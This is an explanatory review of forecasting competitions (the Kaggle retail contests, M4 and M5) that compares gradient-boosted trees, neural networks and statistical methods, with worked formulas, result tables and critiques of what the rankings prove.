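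### Favorita and Recruit: both families together

Corporación Favorita, a grocery chain, asked for forecasts of 16 days of sales for about 210,000 combinations of product and store. Entrants took their boosting features from the Rossmann contest and their networks from the Wikipedia contest. The winning ensemble combined a LightGBM model for all horizons, a set of 16 LightGBM models with one for each day ahead, a feedforward network, and a convolutional network that had come sixth in the Wikipedia contest. The winner trained them on only one, three or five months of the more than four years of data available, because the older data made the forecasts worse on held-out days.

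The two families did about equally well in the Favorita contest. Entries that used only neural networks came second and fourth. The fifth-placed entrant averaged LightGBM with a convolutional and a recurrent network, and each of the three models would have ranked in the top 1% alone, according to LenzDu's *5th Place Solution of Favorita Grocery Sales Forecasting*. The LightGBM model was an upgraded version of code that other entrants had published, so reusing earlier work mattered in this contest too.

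In Recruit, the last of the six contests, entrants forecast daily visitors to 821 restaurants and were given the restaurants' advance reservations. The four winners averaged their LightGBM, XGBoost and feedforward-network models. The entries that used recurrent and convolutional networks came 21st, 23rd and 25th, about 2% behind the winners. Bojer and Meldgaard suggest that the data set, less than a hundredth the size of Favorita's or Wikipedia's, was too small for these networks. A Kalman filter came 33rd, only 2.4% behind the winners.

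The Recruit test period included Golden Week, a cluster of Japanese holidays that appeared only once in the training data. Some entrants relabelled the holidays as Saturdays, the days before them as Fridays and the days after as Mondays, which generally improved their forecasts considerably. The winners did not relabel them. Like aligning the holidays in the Walmart contest, the relabelling relied on knowledge of the calendar and would help almost any method.

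### How large the margins were

Bojer and Meldgaard compared each winner with the better of two simple forecasts, the last value and the seasonal naive. The simple forecast's error was 36% to 37% above the winner's in Store Sales, Wikipedia and Recruit, 42% above in Stormy Weather, 150% above in Favorita and 291% above in Rossmann. An earlier version of their review, *Learnings from Kaggle's Forecasting Competitions* (Bojer and Meldgaard, 2020), also covers the 50th-placed entries. Errors in the table below are relative to the simple forecast's, which is set to 1.

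| Contest | Winner | 50th place |
|---|---|---|
| Walmart Store Sales | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| Walmart Stormy Weather | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Rossmann | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| Wikipedia traffic | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| Corporación Favorita | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| Recruit Restaurant | 0.73 | 0.75 |

Each contest had its own error measure, so a 10% gap in one is not the same as a 10% gap in another.

Much of the 291% margin for Rossmann came from knowing the promotion calendar, which takes no machine learning. Rossmann ran promotions on a 14-day cycle, so a forecast that repeats last week's sales puts promotion sales into weeks without a promotion, or the reverse, about half the time. The median of past sales for the same store, weekday, year and promotion status is a better simple forecast. The winner beat that median by 31%, and beat a 26th-placed mixture of classical methods and XGBoost by 11%.

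The winner led the other top entries by more than 2.5% in Store Sales, Rossmann and Wikipedia. In the other three contests, the top 25 were so close that their order could be due to chance. Both contests won by mixtures of trees and networks are among these three, so their rankings are weak evidence of which family is better.

### Does outside information explain who won?

Bojer and Meldgaard speculate that boosting is especially good at using outside information. Neural networks beat boosting in the Wikipedia contest, which was very large and had no useful outside variables, while both families did well in the other three late contests. Across all six contests, the most useful variables were ones forecasters know in advance, such as promotions, holidays and reservations. Weather and economic figures helped little, even when entrants had the actual values.

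Wikipedia and Rossmann differ in size as well as outside information. Wikipedia had about 130 times as many series, and they had stronger trends than the product-level sales in Favorita and Stormy Weather, which could also count against trees. Favorita helps separate the effects of size and information because it was even larger than Wikipedia but included useful promotion data. Neither family had a clear lead there, so a large data set was evidently not enough to put networks ahead, nor were good outside variables enough to put trees ahead.

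Size alone explains the results nearly as well. Trees did better in the two small late contests, Rossmann and Recruit, and networks matched or beat them in the two large ones, Favorita and Wikipedia. The only evidence that outside information was a separate cause is the difference between those two large contests.

There is also direct evidence that networks can use outside information. Guo and Berkhahn tested several methods on the Rossmann data using only seven raw columns (store, weekday, day, month, year, promotion and state) and no feature engineering. They trained on 200,000 rows sampled from the earliest 90% of the data and tested on the latest 10%. The figures are average percentage errors.

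| Method | Without embeddings | With embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 10.1% | 9.3% |
| Gradient boosting (XGBoost) | 15.2% | 11.5% |
| Random forest | 15.8% | 10.8% |

The network was far more accurate than the trees on the raw columns. Feeding its learned embeddings to the trees closed most of the gap, and the random forest then did slightly better than boosting. The test favours the network somewhat, because its inventors ran the test and averaged five networks, and because the trees had no data on past sales, although averages of past sales were central to Jacobusse's winning entry. The trees did have tuned settings, including 3,000 rounds of boosting.

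Together with the contest result, this suggests that the trees won at Rossmann because someone had already turned the store, calendar and promotion data into averages and counters, rather than because boosting generally uses outside information better. A network with embeddings learned part of that conversion by itself. This difference hardly matters to a forecaster who has good columns or the time to build them, but trees may not make the most of raw identifiers alone.

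The results also fit badly with Bojer and Meldgaard's view that intermittency, the presence of zeros in a series, is among the conditions that favour machine learning. A statistical method won the Stormy Weather contest, where by their count more than 98% of the series were intermittent. Networks won the Wikipedia contest, where only 26% were. Their count also includes any series with a zero in it, and they filled days without records with zeros. It therefore groups a shop that closes on Sundays with a product that sells twice a month, though the two have very different sales patterns.

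### Limits of the evidence

Six contests are too few to separate the effects of size, outside information and date, especially since the software improved between contests. The methods are known only from what entrants chose to post on Kaggle's forums. In the 2020 version of the review, only six of Rossmann's top 25 have a description. Bojer and Meldgaard think it unlikely that users of one method were more willing to share than users of another, but nobody can check this. The number of entrants who tried each method is also unknown, so a family of methods could fill the top places partly because more people used it. Public scripts like the one Jacobusse started from make that more likely.

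Kaggle did not release the hidden outcomes of these contests. Researchers therefore cannot test whether a 1% lead was more than luck, rescore the entries with another error measure, or see which products each method forecast well. All six contests scored only single-number forecasts, so they provide no evidence about how well the methods forecast ranges or quantiles, which a shop needs to set its safety stock.

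Ensembles make it even harder to credit any one algorithm. Jacobusse's entry was a tree ensemble, but it also used a ridge regression, hundreds of rounds of feature selection and models trained on different months. Ablation testing, which removes one part at a time and measures how much accuracy falls, would show which of them mattered. Bojer (2022) proposes this in *Understanding machine learning-based forecasting methods* and judges that we are still at a very early stage in understanding why such methods forecast well.

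## The M4 competition of 2018

While companies were posting data on Kaggle, academic forecasters ran their own contests. Spyros Makridakis, a forecasting researcher, organized the first M competition in 1982, and M4 was the fourth. Unlike Kaggle, M4's organizers released the hidden outcomes and the leading entries' code, so researchers can rescore the competition and rerun its leading methods. Makridakis and Petropoulos (2020), in *The M4 competition*, report that the organizers reproduced almost half of the entries, including the top nine.

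### The data and the scoring

M4 had 100,000 series from finance, industry, macroeconomics, demographics and other domains, and 95,000 of them were yearly, quarterly or monthly. Entrants forecast 6 years, 8 quarters, 18 months, 13 weeks, 14 days or 48 hours ahead, depending on the series. Each series was a list of numbers with a label for its domain and no dates, so entrants could not build columns for holidays or days of the week. The organizers also excluded intermittent series. Half of the yearly series had 29 observations or fewer.

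The main score, the overall weighted average (OWA), combined two error measures. sMAPE is the absolute error as a percentage of the average of the forecast and the actual value, so a forecast of 110 for an actual value of 100 has an error of 10/105, or 9.5%. MASE divides the absolute error by the average error of a seasonal naive forecast on past data. OWA divides each measure by the score of a benchmark called Naïve2 and averages the two ratios, so a value below 1 means the method beat the benchmark. Naïve2 removes the seasonal pattern from a series, repeats the last value and puts the pattern back.

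The organizers' main benchmark, Comb, is the average of three kinds of exponential smoothing: one without a trend, one with a straight-line trend and one with a trend that flattens out. The published sMAPE scores were:

| Method | sMAPE (%) |
|---|---|
| Smyl's hybrid (winner) | 11.4 |
| FFORMA (runner-up) | 11.7 |
| Best single statistical method | 12.0 |
| Comb | 12.6 |
| Naïve2 | 13.6 |
| Organizers' recurrent network | 21.2 |
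| Organizers' feedforward network | 21.7 |

The winner's error was 9.4% below Comb's. Earlier M competitions had found that simple methods were about as accurate as complex ones, so Makridakis and Petropoulos present this margin as a break with 40 years of results. However, the organizers' two plain neural networks had errors more than 50% above Naïve2's. According to the University of Nicosia's *The M competitions and their far reaching contributions to the theory*, all six pure machine-learning entries lost to Comb, and only one beat Naïve2.

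### The winner: smoothing and a network trained together

Slawek Smyl, a data scientist at Uber, won with a hybrid of exponential smoothing and a recurrent network. Smyl, Ranganathan and Pasqua (2018) explain in *M4 Forecasting Competition* that networks trained on many series tend to produce forecasts that are too alike. Smyl therefore gave each series its own smoothing model and trained one network across all series of the same frequency. Smyl (2020) describes the steps in *A hybrid method of exponential smoothing and recurrent neural networks*.

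The smoothing part tracks a level and a set of seasonal factors for each series. For quarterly data, the updates are

new level = α × (value / seasonal factor) + (1 − α) × old level

new seasonal factor = β × (value / new level) + (1 − β) × old seasonal factor

Suppose the level is 200, the fourth-quarter factor is 1.2, α is 0.5 and β is 0.1. A fourth-quarter value of 252 is 210 after seasonal adjustment, so the level rises to 205. The factor for the next fourth quarter becomes 1.203.

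The program divides each value in a recent window by the latest level and by that value's seasonal factor, which puts large and small series on the same scale, and then takes the logarithm. The value of 252 becomes log(252 / (205 × 1.2)), or about 0.024. The network takes these adjusted values and outputs adjusted forecasts for the whole horizon at once, and the program reverses the steps. If the output for the next fourth quarter is 0.03, the forecast is exp(0.03) × 205 × 1.203, or about 254. The smoothing formulas have no trend term, so the network must predict any growth.

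Smyl trained both parts together. Each training step adjusts the network's shared weights and the series' own α, β and starting seasonal factors to reduce the forecast error. This changes the levels, so the program recalculates every network input on each pass through the data. In an ordinary pipeline, the user removes the seasonal pattern first and never revises that step based on the forecasts.

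Getting this to work took several further changes:

- The models tended to forecast too high, probably because of the logarithms. Smyl trained them on quantiles slightly below the median, typically the 45th to the 49th percentile.
- Smyl added a penalty for levels that moved unevenly, since the network otherwise fitted leftover seasonal patterns. He thinks that the entry might not have won without it.
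- The final forecasts averaged six to nine training runs and the last four or five passes of each run. For yearly, weekly, daily and hourly data, Smyl also trained several networks side by side and assigned each series to the ones that had forecast it best.

Smyl wrote the method in C++ with DyNet, a library that can build a different calculation for each series. He doubted that it could be written in Keras, a popular high-level package for neural networks. He chose a separate architecture for each frequency by reasoning, intuition and tests on held-out data. He called preparing data for such networks "an experiment-intensive art".

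Changing the smoothness penalty by half made little difference, nor did increasing the size of the network's internal state beyond 30. But the method did poorly on daily and weekly series, and Smyl later traced much of the problem to the learning rate for the smoothing coefficients, which were still changing when training ended. Tripling that rate made these forecasts as accurate as those of the best benchmarks.

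### The runner-up: boosted trees that choose weights

*FFORMA* (Montero-Manso, Athanasopoulos and colleagues, 2020) used XGBoost to weight the forecasts of standard methods. The trees did not forecast any series themselves. The University of Nicosia counts seven statistical methods and one machine-learning method among the standard methods.

The training table has one row per series, not per date. The team held back the end of each series, ran every method on the rest and recorded its error on the held-back part. The input columns describe features of the series, such as its length and the strength of its trend and seasonality. The trees use these columns to produce one score per method, and the softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1.

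Suppose three methods have errors of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.5 on one series. Equal weights give an average error of 1.1, which is the loss that training tries to reduce. The slope of this loss with respect to a method's score is

weight × (method's error − average error)

The three slopes are about −0.10, −0.03 and +0.13. XGBoost uses these slopes to grow its next tree, which raises the scores of the first two methods and lowers the third for series with similar features. If the weights end up at 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the average error falls to 0.93. Forecasts of 100, 104 and 120 for the next month would then combine to 103.2.

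This design avoids the trend problem described earlier, because the trees only output weights for the statistical methods, which can extrapolate a trend. It also needs many series, because each series supplies only one training row. FFORMA is strong evidence that boosted trees can learn which method suits which series, but it provides little evidence of how well the trees forecast on their own.

The two leaders were close enough that their order reversed on a sample of 1,000 monthly series. *Foundation or Formula?* (2026) reports an OWA of 0.831 for FFORMA and 0.848 for Smyl's hybrid on that sample. Both still beat every pretrained forecasting model in the comparison.

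### A median of four methods

Fotios Petropoulos and Ivan Svetunkov came sixth with a much simpler entry. They forecast each series with four statistical methods: exponential smoothing, a variant called complex exponential smoothing, ARIMA (which predicts from past values and past forecast errors) and a version of the theta method (which blends a straight-line trend with exponential smoothing). They then took the median of the four forecasts for each future date, which limits the effect of one bad forecast. If the forecasts are 98, 101, 103 and 140, the median is 102, while the mean is 110.5.

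Makridakis and Petropoulos report that each of the top six entries beat Comb by more than 5%, so the median's sMAPE was at most about 11.9, less than 2% above FFORMA's. The median used no features, learned no weights and needed no training across series. For a forecaster with a few hundred unrelated monthly series, that is a strong argument for trying it before any machine-learning method.

### Machine learning out of the box

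The organizers deliberately kept their neural networks basic. They removed a straight-line trend and the seasonal pattern from each series, then trained a separate network on it to predict each value from the previous three. A yearly series with 29 observations provides only 26 training rows.

The two neural networks' poor scores partly reflect the software of the time. Löning and Király (2020), in *Forecasting with sktime*, rebuilt both with newer packages. The sMAPE fell from 21.7 to 16.5 for the feedforward network and from 21.2 to 15.1 for the recurrent one. They think improvements to the packages are the likely reason. Both networks were still less accurate than Naïve2.

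Löning and Király also tested tree ensembles, so their study comes closest to a test of default trees on M4. They trained a random forest and an XGBoost model on each series separately, using 500 trees per model and default values for all other settings. They removed the trend and seasonality first and forecast recursively. The table shows OWA, where lower is better and Naïve2 scores 1. The last column weights each frequency by its number of series, so it differs slightly from the official totals.

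| Method | Yearly | Quarterly | Monthly | Weekly | Daily | Hourly | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of series | 23,000 | 24,000 | 48,000 | 359 | 4,227 | 414 | 100,000 |
| Smyl's hybrid | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 1.05 | 0.44 | 0.83 |
| FFORMA | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 1.02 | 0.48 | 0.85 |
| Comb | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 1.51 | 0.91 |
| Best pure machine-learning entry | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 1.07 | 0.63 | 0.93 |
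| Random forest, near default | 0.97 | 1.01 | 0.99 | 1.02 | 1.08 | 0.49 | 0.99 |
| XGBoost, near default | 1.02 | 1.09 | 1.12 | 1.11 | 1.15 | 0.50 | 1.09 |

Overall, the forest barely matched Naïve2, and XGBoost was worse. The number of trees may explain part of the gap between the forest and XGBoost, since too many trees can harm boosting but not a forest. XGBoost ran for 500 rounds, five times its default, and many of the series were short, so the default might have done better.

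When Löning and Király tuned the number of past values used as inputs, the forest's overall OWA worsened from 0.99 to 1.05. They chose that number using a single held-out stretch of each series, which gives a noisy estimate when the series is short. Training a forest on the errors of the best single statistical method, a version of theta, also worsened that method's OWA, from 0.88 to 0.93. A hybrid therefore doesn't gain much just from combining two methods, and Smyl's joint training across series probably mattered.

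The exception is the hourly series, where the near-default forest scored 0.49, far ahead of Comb and not significantly different from either leading entry. Each hourly series has at least 700 observations, which gives a tree much more to learn from. Riba, Malan and Mudimu (2023), in *Machine learning methods do have a place in univariate time series forecasting*, object that averaging over 100,000 series hides results like this. The 414 hourly series are less than half a percent of the total, so they hardly affect the ranking. The average also hides that both leading entries were less accurate than Naïve2 on daily data.

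M4 is thus evidence against using default machine learning, whether trees or networks, on short series without outside information. It didn't test the default that most forecasters would use today, a single LightGBM model trained on all the series at once. Löning and Király fitted their trees to each series separately, while both leading entries learned across series.

M4 also did not settle whether a neural network needs a statistical component. *N-BEATS* (2019) describes a pure neural network that beat Smyl's hybrid on every subset tested, but in the results later reported in *Topological Attention for Time Series Forecasting* (2021), N-BEATS was only ahead by less than 1% on OWA. The N-BEATS designers worked after the outcomes were public, an advantage Smyl did not have. N-BEATS is also a specially built architecture.

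### What practitioners found missing

M4 left out much of the information a retailer has. In *The M4 Forecasting Competition*, Fry and Brundage (2019), who were practitioners, described how the contest differed from the forecasting problems they worked on. According to Bojer and Meldgaard's summary, Fry and Brundage wanted more weekly, daily and hourly series, outside variables such as prices and promotions, and the business hierarchy, meaning which products belong to which department and store. In their experience, machine learning and training across series clearly beat statistical methods on these business problems. They suspected that pure machine-learning methods did badly in M4 because this information was missing.

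The company behind ForecastPro, the forecasting software that did best on M4's weekly series, similarly complained that many of those series did not look like the ones its customers forecast. The hierarchy matters because it shows which level to forecast at. Sales of one flavour of yoghurt in one shop may be too erratic to forecast well, while total yoghurt sales across the chain follow a clear pattern.

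Missing information cannot fully explain the poor results, though. Kaggle's Wikipedia contest had no prices or promotions either, yet neural networks did best there. Its series were daily, covered the same dates and came from one website, so a network could learn patterns that many pages shared. Most M4 series were short and came from unrelated sources. Default trees also did well on M4's hourly series without outside variables.

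The M4 organizers accepted the criticism. For M5, which boosted trees won two years later, they supplied prices, events and a full product hierarchy.

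## The M5 competition: what the winning entries did

M5 ran on Kaggle from March to June 2020. It had an accuracy track for single-number forecasts and an uncertainty track for ranges. The accuracy track drew 5,507 teams, compared with M4's 63 participants. Most of the winning forecasts came from LightGBM.

### The data and the score

Entrants forecast 28 days of sales for the 30,490 Walmart series, one for each product in each store. Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos (2020), in *The M5 Accuracy competition*, explain that the organizers also added these series up by store, state, category and department. This gave 42,840 series in total on 12 levels, from single products in single stores to one series for total sales. Teams submitted only the product-store forecasts, and the organizers summed them for the other levels.

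The data included weekly prices for each product in each store, a calendar of holidays and sporting events, and the days when each state allowed purchases with federal food benefits. Until the end of May, a public leaderboard scored the entries on 28 days of hidden sales. The organizers then released those sales, and teams forecast the next 28 days with no feedback.

Each series had its own error score:

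RMSSE = √(mean squared forecast error ÷ mean squared day-to-day change in past sales)

If a series' squared forecast errors average 9 and its squared day-to-day changes averaged 16, its score is √(9/16), or 0.75. The overall score, WRMSSE, is a weighted average of these scores. The 12 levels count equally, and within each level, series are weighted by their dollar sales over the last 28 days of training data. The series for total sales therefore counts as much as all 30,490 product-store series together.

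The organizers chose squared errors because absolute errors favor forecasts of zero for slow sellers. Suppose a product sells 0, 0, 0, 2 and 3 units on five days. A forecast of 0 has a total absolute error of 5, and a forecast of the average, 1, has a total of 6. With squared errors, the average does better, with a total of 8 against 13 for the zero forecast.

### A large gain at the top and a small one at the bottom

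The winner's error was 0.520, which was 22.4% lower than the 0.671 of the best of the organizers' 24 benchmarks. That benchmark fitted exponential smoothing to each product-store series and added up the forecasts. Every team in the top 50 beat it by more than 14%.

| Entry | Total sales | Store-department | Product | Product-state | Product-store | All 12 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of series | 1 | 70 | 3,049 | 9,147 | 30,490 | 42,840 |
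| 1st: LightGBM | 0.199 | 0.573 | 0.966 | 0.929 | 0.884 | 0.520 |
| 2nd: LightGBM with N-BEATS | 0.186 | 0.594 | 1.023 | 0.964 | 0.907 | 0.528 |
| 3rd: recurrent networks | 0.236 | 0.600 | 0.950 | 0.917 | 0.875 | 0.536 |
| 4th: LightGBM | 0.254 | 0.579 | 0.963 | 0.928 | 0.886 | 0.536 |
| 5th: LightGBM, rescaled | 0.213 | 0.595 | 0.995 | 0.950 | 0.897 | 0.536 |
| Exponential smoothing | 0.426 | 0.728 | 1.012 | 0.969 | 0.915 | 0.671 |
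| Seasonal naive | 0.560 | 0.888 | 1.223 | 1.205 | 1.176 | 0.847 |

On average, the top 50 teams beat exponential smoothing by 40% on total sales but by only about 3% on the three product levels. Those levels contain 42,686 of the 42,840 series but accounted for only about 6% of the winner's overall gain. The second-placed entry was slightly worse than exponential smoothing at the product level. The third-placed entry, which used neural networks, had the best scores in the top 50 for products and for products by state.

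### The five winning entries

YeonJun In, an undergraduate in South Korea with little forecasting experience, took first place with an average of LightGBM models trained on overlapping parts of the data. In and Jung (2022), in *Simple averaging of direct and recursive forecasts via partial pooling*, describe the method as a middle course between one model for all series and one model per series. The winner trained a model for each store (10), each category within a store (30) and each department within a store (70), using both recursive and direct forecasting, for a total of 220 models. Each series belonged to one group of each type, so it received six forecasts, which In averaged with equal weights.

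YeonJun In tested the models on the last four 28-day windows of known sales. The recursive models were more accurate on average than the direct ones, but their errors varied more, so the final entry used both. All the models used the Tweedie loss, and their inputs were past sales, prices, promotions, events, the calendar and product identifiers.

Matthias Anderer, who placed second, trained one LightGBM model per store, without any columns of past sales, and used a neural network, N-BEATS, to correct the overall level. *Hierarchical forecasting with a top-down alignment of independent level forecasts* (Anderer and Li, 2021) describes the correction. N-BEATS forecast total sales, where the pattern is smooth. Anderer then multiplied the gradient of LightGBM's squared-error loss by a number λ whenever the forecast was too low, and chose the λ that brought the summed product forecasts closest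 to the N-BEATS forecast. The multipliers act during training, although the organizers' summary describes them as adjustments to finished forecasts.

For a leaf with sales of 0, 0, 0, 2 and 3, the best forecast under this loss is 5λ/(3 + 2λ). This equals 1 when λ is 1, and 0.97 when λ is 0.95, the value Anderer chose. A 3% change hardly matters for one product, but it shifts the total across thousands. The final entry averaged five models per store with λ between 0.90 and 0.99. On the previous 28 days, the best value would have been 1.16, so the right correction changed from raising forecasts to lowering them within a month.

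Anderer took the LightGBM settings and the basic columns from another entrant's public notebook. The settings included a learning rate of 0.2 and random sampling of rows and columns. He also tried DeepAR on the product series but could not beat LightGBM with it.

Yunho Jeon and Sihyeon Seong took third place without using trees. They averaged 43 recurrent networks based on DeepAR, saved during 12 training runs. DeepAR trains on actual past sales but forecasts from its own samples, so it gets inputs when forecasting that were not in its training data. Jeon and Seong removed this mismatch by feeding the network sampled values during training too (*Robust recurrent network model for intermittent time-series forecasting*, 2022). They chose which networks to keep by testing them on fourteen 28-day windows, more than any other team in the top five used.

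Masanori Miyahara's fourth-place entry used 40 direct LightGBM models, one for each combination of store and forecast week, all trained with the Tweedie loss. Miyahara did not optimize the training parameters, so this entry comes closest among the top five to supporting the claim that trees win without tuning. However, it did not use LightGBM entirely at its defaults, because the Tweedie loss is not the default. Makridakis and colleagues also do not report where the training parameter values came from.

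**Fifth place** went to Alan Lahoud, who trained one recursive LightGBM model for each of the seven departments, using a Poisson loss, which suits counts. Lahoud then rescaled the forecasts to match each store department's average over the previous 28 days. If a department had averaged 1,000 units a day and its forecasts averaged 950, every forecast in it rose by 5.3%. This corrects drift in recursive forecasts, but it also removes any real change in average sales.

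### Why the Tweedie loss suits sales with many zeros

Three of the top five entries, including the recurrent networks, used the Tweedie loss. It comes from a family of probability distributions in which

variance = φ × mean^ρ

Here φ (phi) sets the overall spread, and ρ (rho) is between 1 and 2. Damato, Rubattu and colleagues note in *Intermittent time series forecasting* (2026) that such a distribution has a spike of probability at exactly zero and a long tail of positive values. Daily sales of a slow-moving product look similar, with no sales on most days, one or two units on some, and occasionally ten.

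If φ is 2 and ρ is 1.5, the probability of a day without sales is e^(−√mean). That is 14% for a product averaging 4 units a day, 37% for one averaging 1 unit, and 61% for one averaging a quarter of a unit. The distribution produces more zeros as the mean falls, so zeros don't need a separate model. A bell curve would give slow-selling products a substantial chance of negative sales.

With this loss, LightGBM adds up trees to build the logarithm of the forecast, so the forecast is always positive. The slope of the loss with respect to that logarithm is

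(forecast − actual) × forecast^(1 − ρ)

If all the rows in a leaf share one forecast, the slopes of the Tweedie loss cancel when that forecast equals the average outcome. The leaf with sales of 0, 0, 0, 2 and 3 still gets a forecast of 1, as with squared error. Minimizing the Tweedie loss therefore leads to forecasting the mean, which WRMSSE also rewards.

The Tweedie loss mainly changes how much each product influences the trees. With squared error, the best sellers decide almost every split. In the earlier comparison of products selling 2,000 units and 2 units a day, a 10% miss on the larger product counts a million times as much as a 10% miss on the smaller one. With the Tweedie loss at ρ = 1.5, it counts about 32 times as much, so splits that help slow sellers have a chance of being chosen. Taking logarithms of sales would also shrink the gap, but the logarithm of zero is undefined.

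The Tweedie loss is also used outside contests. *Hierarchical Forecasting at Scale* (2023) describes an e-commerce company whose main forecasting system uses LightGBM with this loss. It was not essential in the M5, though, since Anderer and Lahoud finished in the top five with other losses.

### The black-box explanation

Januschowski and colleagues had expected deep learning to do best on data like M5's, and they explain LightGBM's success by how entrants could use their time. LightGBM trains quickly, already includes the Tweedie loss and needed no changes to its code, so entrants had time to work on input columns, validation and ensembling. A neural network is riskier in a contest with a deadline, because a team must understand its architecture well before adapting it.

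Trees also make it easier to build on other people's work. An entrant can copy a price column from a public notebook into a new table within minutes, but a component of someone else's neural network is often hard to reuse. Entrants posted about 650 notebooks during M5, and Anderer's entry started from one of them.

The top five entries mostly fit this account. An undergraduate won by carefully combining models built with an unmodified package. Jeon and Seong had to change how DeepAR trained and program the Tweedie loss themselves, since no deep-learning forecasting package offered it. Their third place shows that a network could match the trees with enough work, and Januschowski and colleagues agree that networks can be very competitive when experts use them. Their account is more about the effort needed to get a good forecast than the best accuracy either family can reach.

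This is still an interpretation, because nobody recorded how many hours the teams spent or ran an experiment in which equally skilled teams used different methods.

### How much the top ranks prove

Only 415 of the 5,507 teams, or 7.5%, beat exponential smoothing. In *Commentary on the M5 forecasting competition*, Kolassa (2021) provocatively suggests treating this as a rough estimate of a newcomer's chance of beating the benchmark. Some teams did not try very hard. Most made a single submission, and 2,939 submitted nothing in the final month. Even if all 415 successful teams were among the 2,568 that submitted in the final month, the success rate for that group would be only 16%. Another 257 teams had submitted a forecast that would have beaten the benchmark but chose a different one for the final ranking, probably because their validation scores misled them.

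Kolassa replies that if lack of effort explains the low figure, then beating exponential smoothing takes more work than assembling a machine-learning pipeline. Many of the losing teams probably also used LightGBM, since M5's public notebooks focused on it. The result is therefore evidence against the idea that tree software forecasts well by itself.

Only 17 of the top 50 teams described their methods, even after several emails from the organizers. Nearly all of the 17 used LightGBM, sometimes with a Kalman filter, a regression or neural networks. Makridakis and colleagues conclude that all 50 used machine learning, but they had no descriptions from the other 33.

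A more basic problem, as in the earlier Kaggle contests, is that nobody knows how many entrants used each method, because privacy rules kept that information from the M5 organizers. Suppose 4,000 teams used trees and 40 of them reached the top 50, while 400 teams used networks and 8 of them did. Trees would hold five times as many of the top places, but a network team would have been twice as likely to get one. In Kaggle's 2019 and 2020 user surveys, random forests and gradient-boosted trees were the second and third most popular techniques, ahead of every kind of neural network, so trees would probably have filled many of the top places even if they were no more accurate.

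Kolassa doesn't attribute the success of boosted trees to chance, however, because they have done well in many contests. Chance may have played a larger part in the order of the leading entries, because Kaggle rewards risky forecasts. A team loses little by finishing 50th instead of 20th but gains a lot by reaching the top 10. Ma and Fildes (2021), in *The performance of the global bottom-up approach in the M5 accuracy competition*, tested the ranking by rerunning the winner's code on five successive 28-day windows. The table also shows the scores that the fourth-placed team reported for the same windows, and those of a single LightGBM model. Ma and Fildes trained that model on the 70 store-department series and split its forecasts among products by their recent share of sales.

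| Window | Winning entry | Fourth-placed entry | One model at store-department level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (earliest) | 0.617 | 0.630 | 0.534 |
| 2 | 0.632 | 0.656 | 0.631 |
| 3 | 0.518 | 0.509 | 0.509 |
| 4 (public leaderboard) | 0.634 | 0.613 | 0.576 |
| 5 (final ranking) | 0.518 | 0.535 | 0.567 |

The single store-department model beat the winning entry in four of the five windows, but not in the one that decided the contest. The fourth-placed team was surprised by its result. Ma and Fildes call the final ranking "somewhat of a lottery".

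They trace the instability to errors that products share. If 100 product forecasts are each off by one unit in random directions, their total is off by about 10 units. If they are all off in the same direction, perhaps because of the weather, the total is off by 100. LightGBM's training reduces the error on each row without accounting for whether errors run in the same direction, but most of M5's score depended on totals.

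At the product-store level, the results were much more stable. Global LightGBM models beat separate linear regressions on each series in all five windows, scoring between 0.81 and 0.87 compared with 0.91 to 0.95. M5 therefore provides solid evidence that pooled trees beat local regressions, but much weaker evidence that trees beat equally well-built networks.

### What the accuracy gain is worth to a shop

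The winning entry was more accurate than exponential smoothing on only 58.5% of the series, according to Kolassa. On 19.3% of them, exponential smoothing beat all five prize-winners. WRMSSE gives more weight to expensive and fast-selling products, so an entry could win without doing well on most series. When the organizers compared the top 50 by their average rank across all series, the winner came 13th and Anderer 47th.

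Kolassa thinks Walmart's pricing also made exponential smoothing look better. Walmart keeps prices steadily low and runs few promotions, so its sales are easier to predict from past sales alone. A method that can use the promotion calendar should have a larger advantage at a retailer with frequent promotions, as it did at Rossmann.

A better forecast also doesn't always change what a shop orders. If a product sells 3 units in a week, a forecast of 4 is more accurate than 6. But if the shelf is empty and the shop can only order packs of 8, it orders one pack either way. Of 929 products at a European retailer that Kolassa worked with, only 18% could be ordered one at a time, and the most common pack size was 12. Kolassa therefore doubts that small gains in accuracy do much for everyday stock levels, though he expects them to matter during promotions, when shops order many packs at once.

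The organizers had cited studies linking small accuracy gains to large savings in stock. Kolassa objects that those studies relied on monthly sales of a whole pharmaceutical company, data on aircraft spare parts, and unrealistic assumptions about retail. He argues from pack sizes and did not simulate stock levels, so the value of M5's 3% gain at the product levels is still unmeasured.

### From single numbers to ranges

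Entrants in M5's uncertainty track forecast nine quantiles of each series, from the 0.5% to the 99.5% level, and were scored with the quantile loss. For a quantile q, this loss is q times the shortfall when sales exceed the forecast, and (1 − q) times the excess when sales fall below it. For the 97.5% quantile, a forecast of 6 has a loss of 1.95 if sales are 8 but only 0.05 if sales are 4, so the best forecast is one that sales rarely exceed.

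Boosted trees usually predict one number per row. The leading entrants got quantiles from them in two ways. Some trained LightGBM with the quantile loss, which takes a separate model for each quantile. Others added the spread of past errors to their ordinary forecasts. Software also existed for training trees to predict the parameters of a probability distribution, but the top entrants did not use this approach.

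Januschowski and colleagues propose another method, the level set forecaster. It takes a trained model and groups the training rows that received the same forecast, merging groups with similar forecasts until each has enough rows. To forecast a quantile for a new day, it finds the group that matches the new forecast and takes the quantile of the actual sales in that group. If the forecast is 1.2 and the matching group has 200 rows, the 97.5% quantile is roughly the 195th-smallest sales figure. The model needs no retraining, and the range is wider where past sales varied more.

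This method had an average quantile loss of 0.356 on the product-store series when applied to the winning entry of the accuracy track. The winner of the uncertainty track scored 0.336, and the next four teams scored between 0.347 and 0.361. Most of the method's weakness was in the upper tail, which matters most for safety stock. Its loss was 20% higher than the uncertainty winner's at the 97.5% quantile and 57% higher at the 99.5% quantile.

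Januschowski and colleagues conclude that the method would have ranked among the top five at the product-store level, but they compared it only with the five teams that led overall. The sixth-placed team had the best score at that level, according to *A white-boxed ISSM approach to estimate uncertainty distributions of Walmart sales* (2021). That team used a state-space model, a statistical relative of exponential smoothing, instead of trees.

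Very simple methods also did well there. Kolassa took the quantiles directly from each product's sales history, separately for each weekday, and the result was competitive with the top 50 on the product-store series. It did poorly at higher levels of aggregation, where sales are smoother and seasonal.

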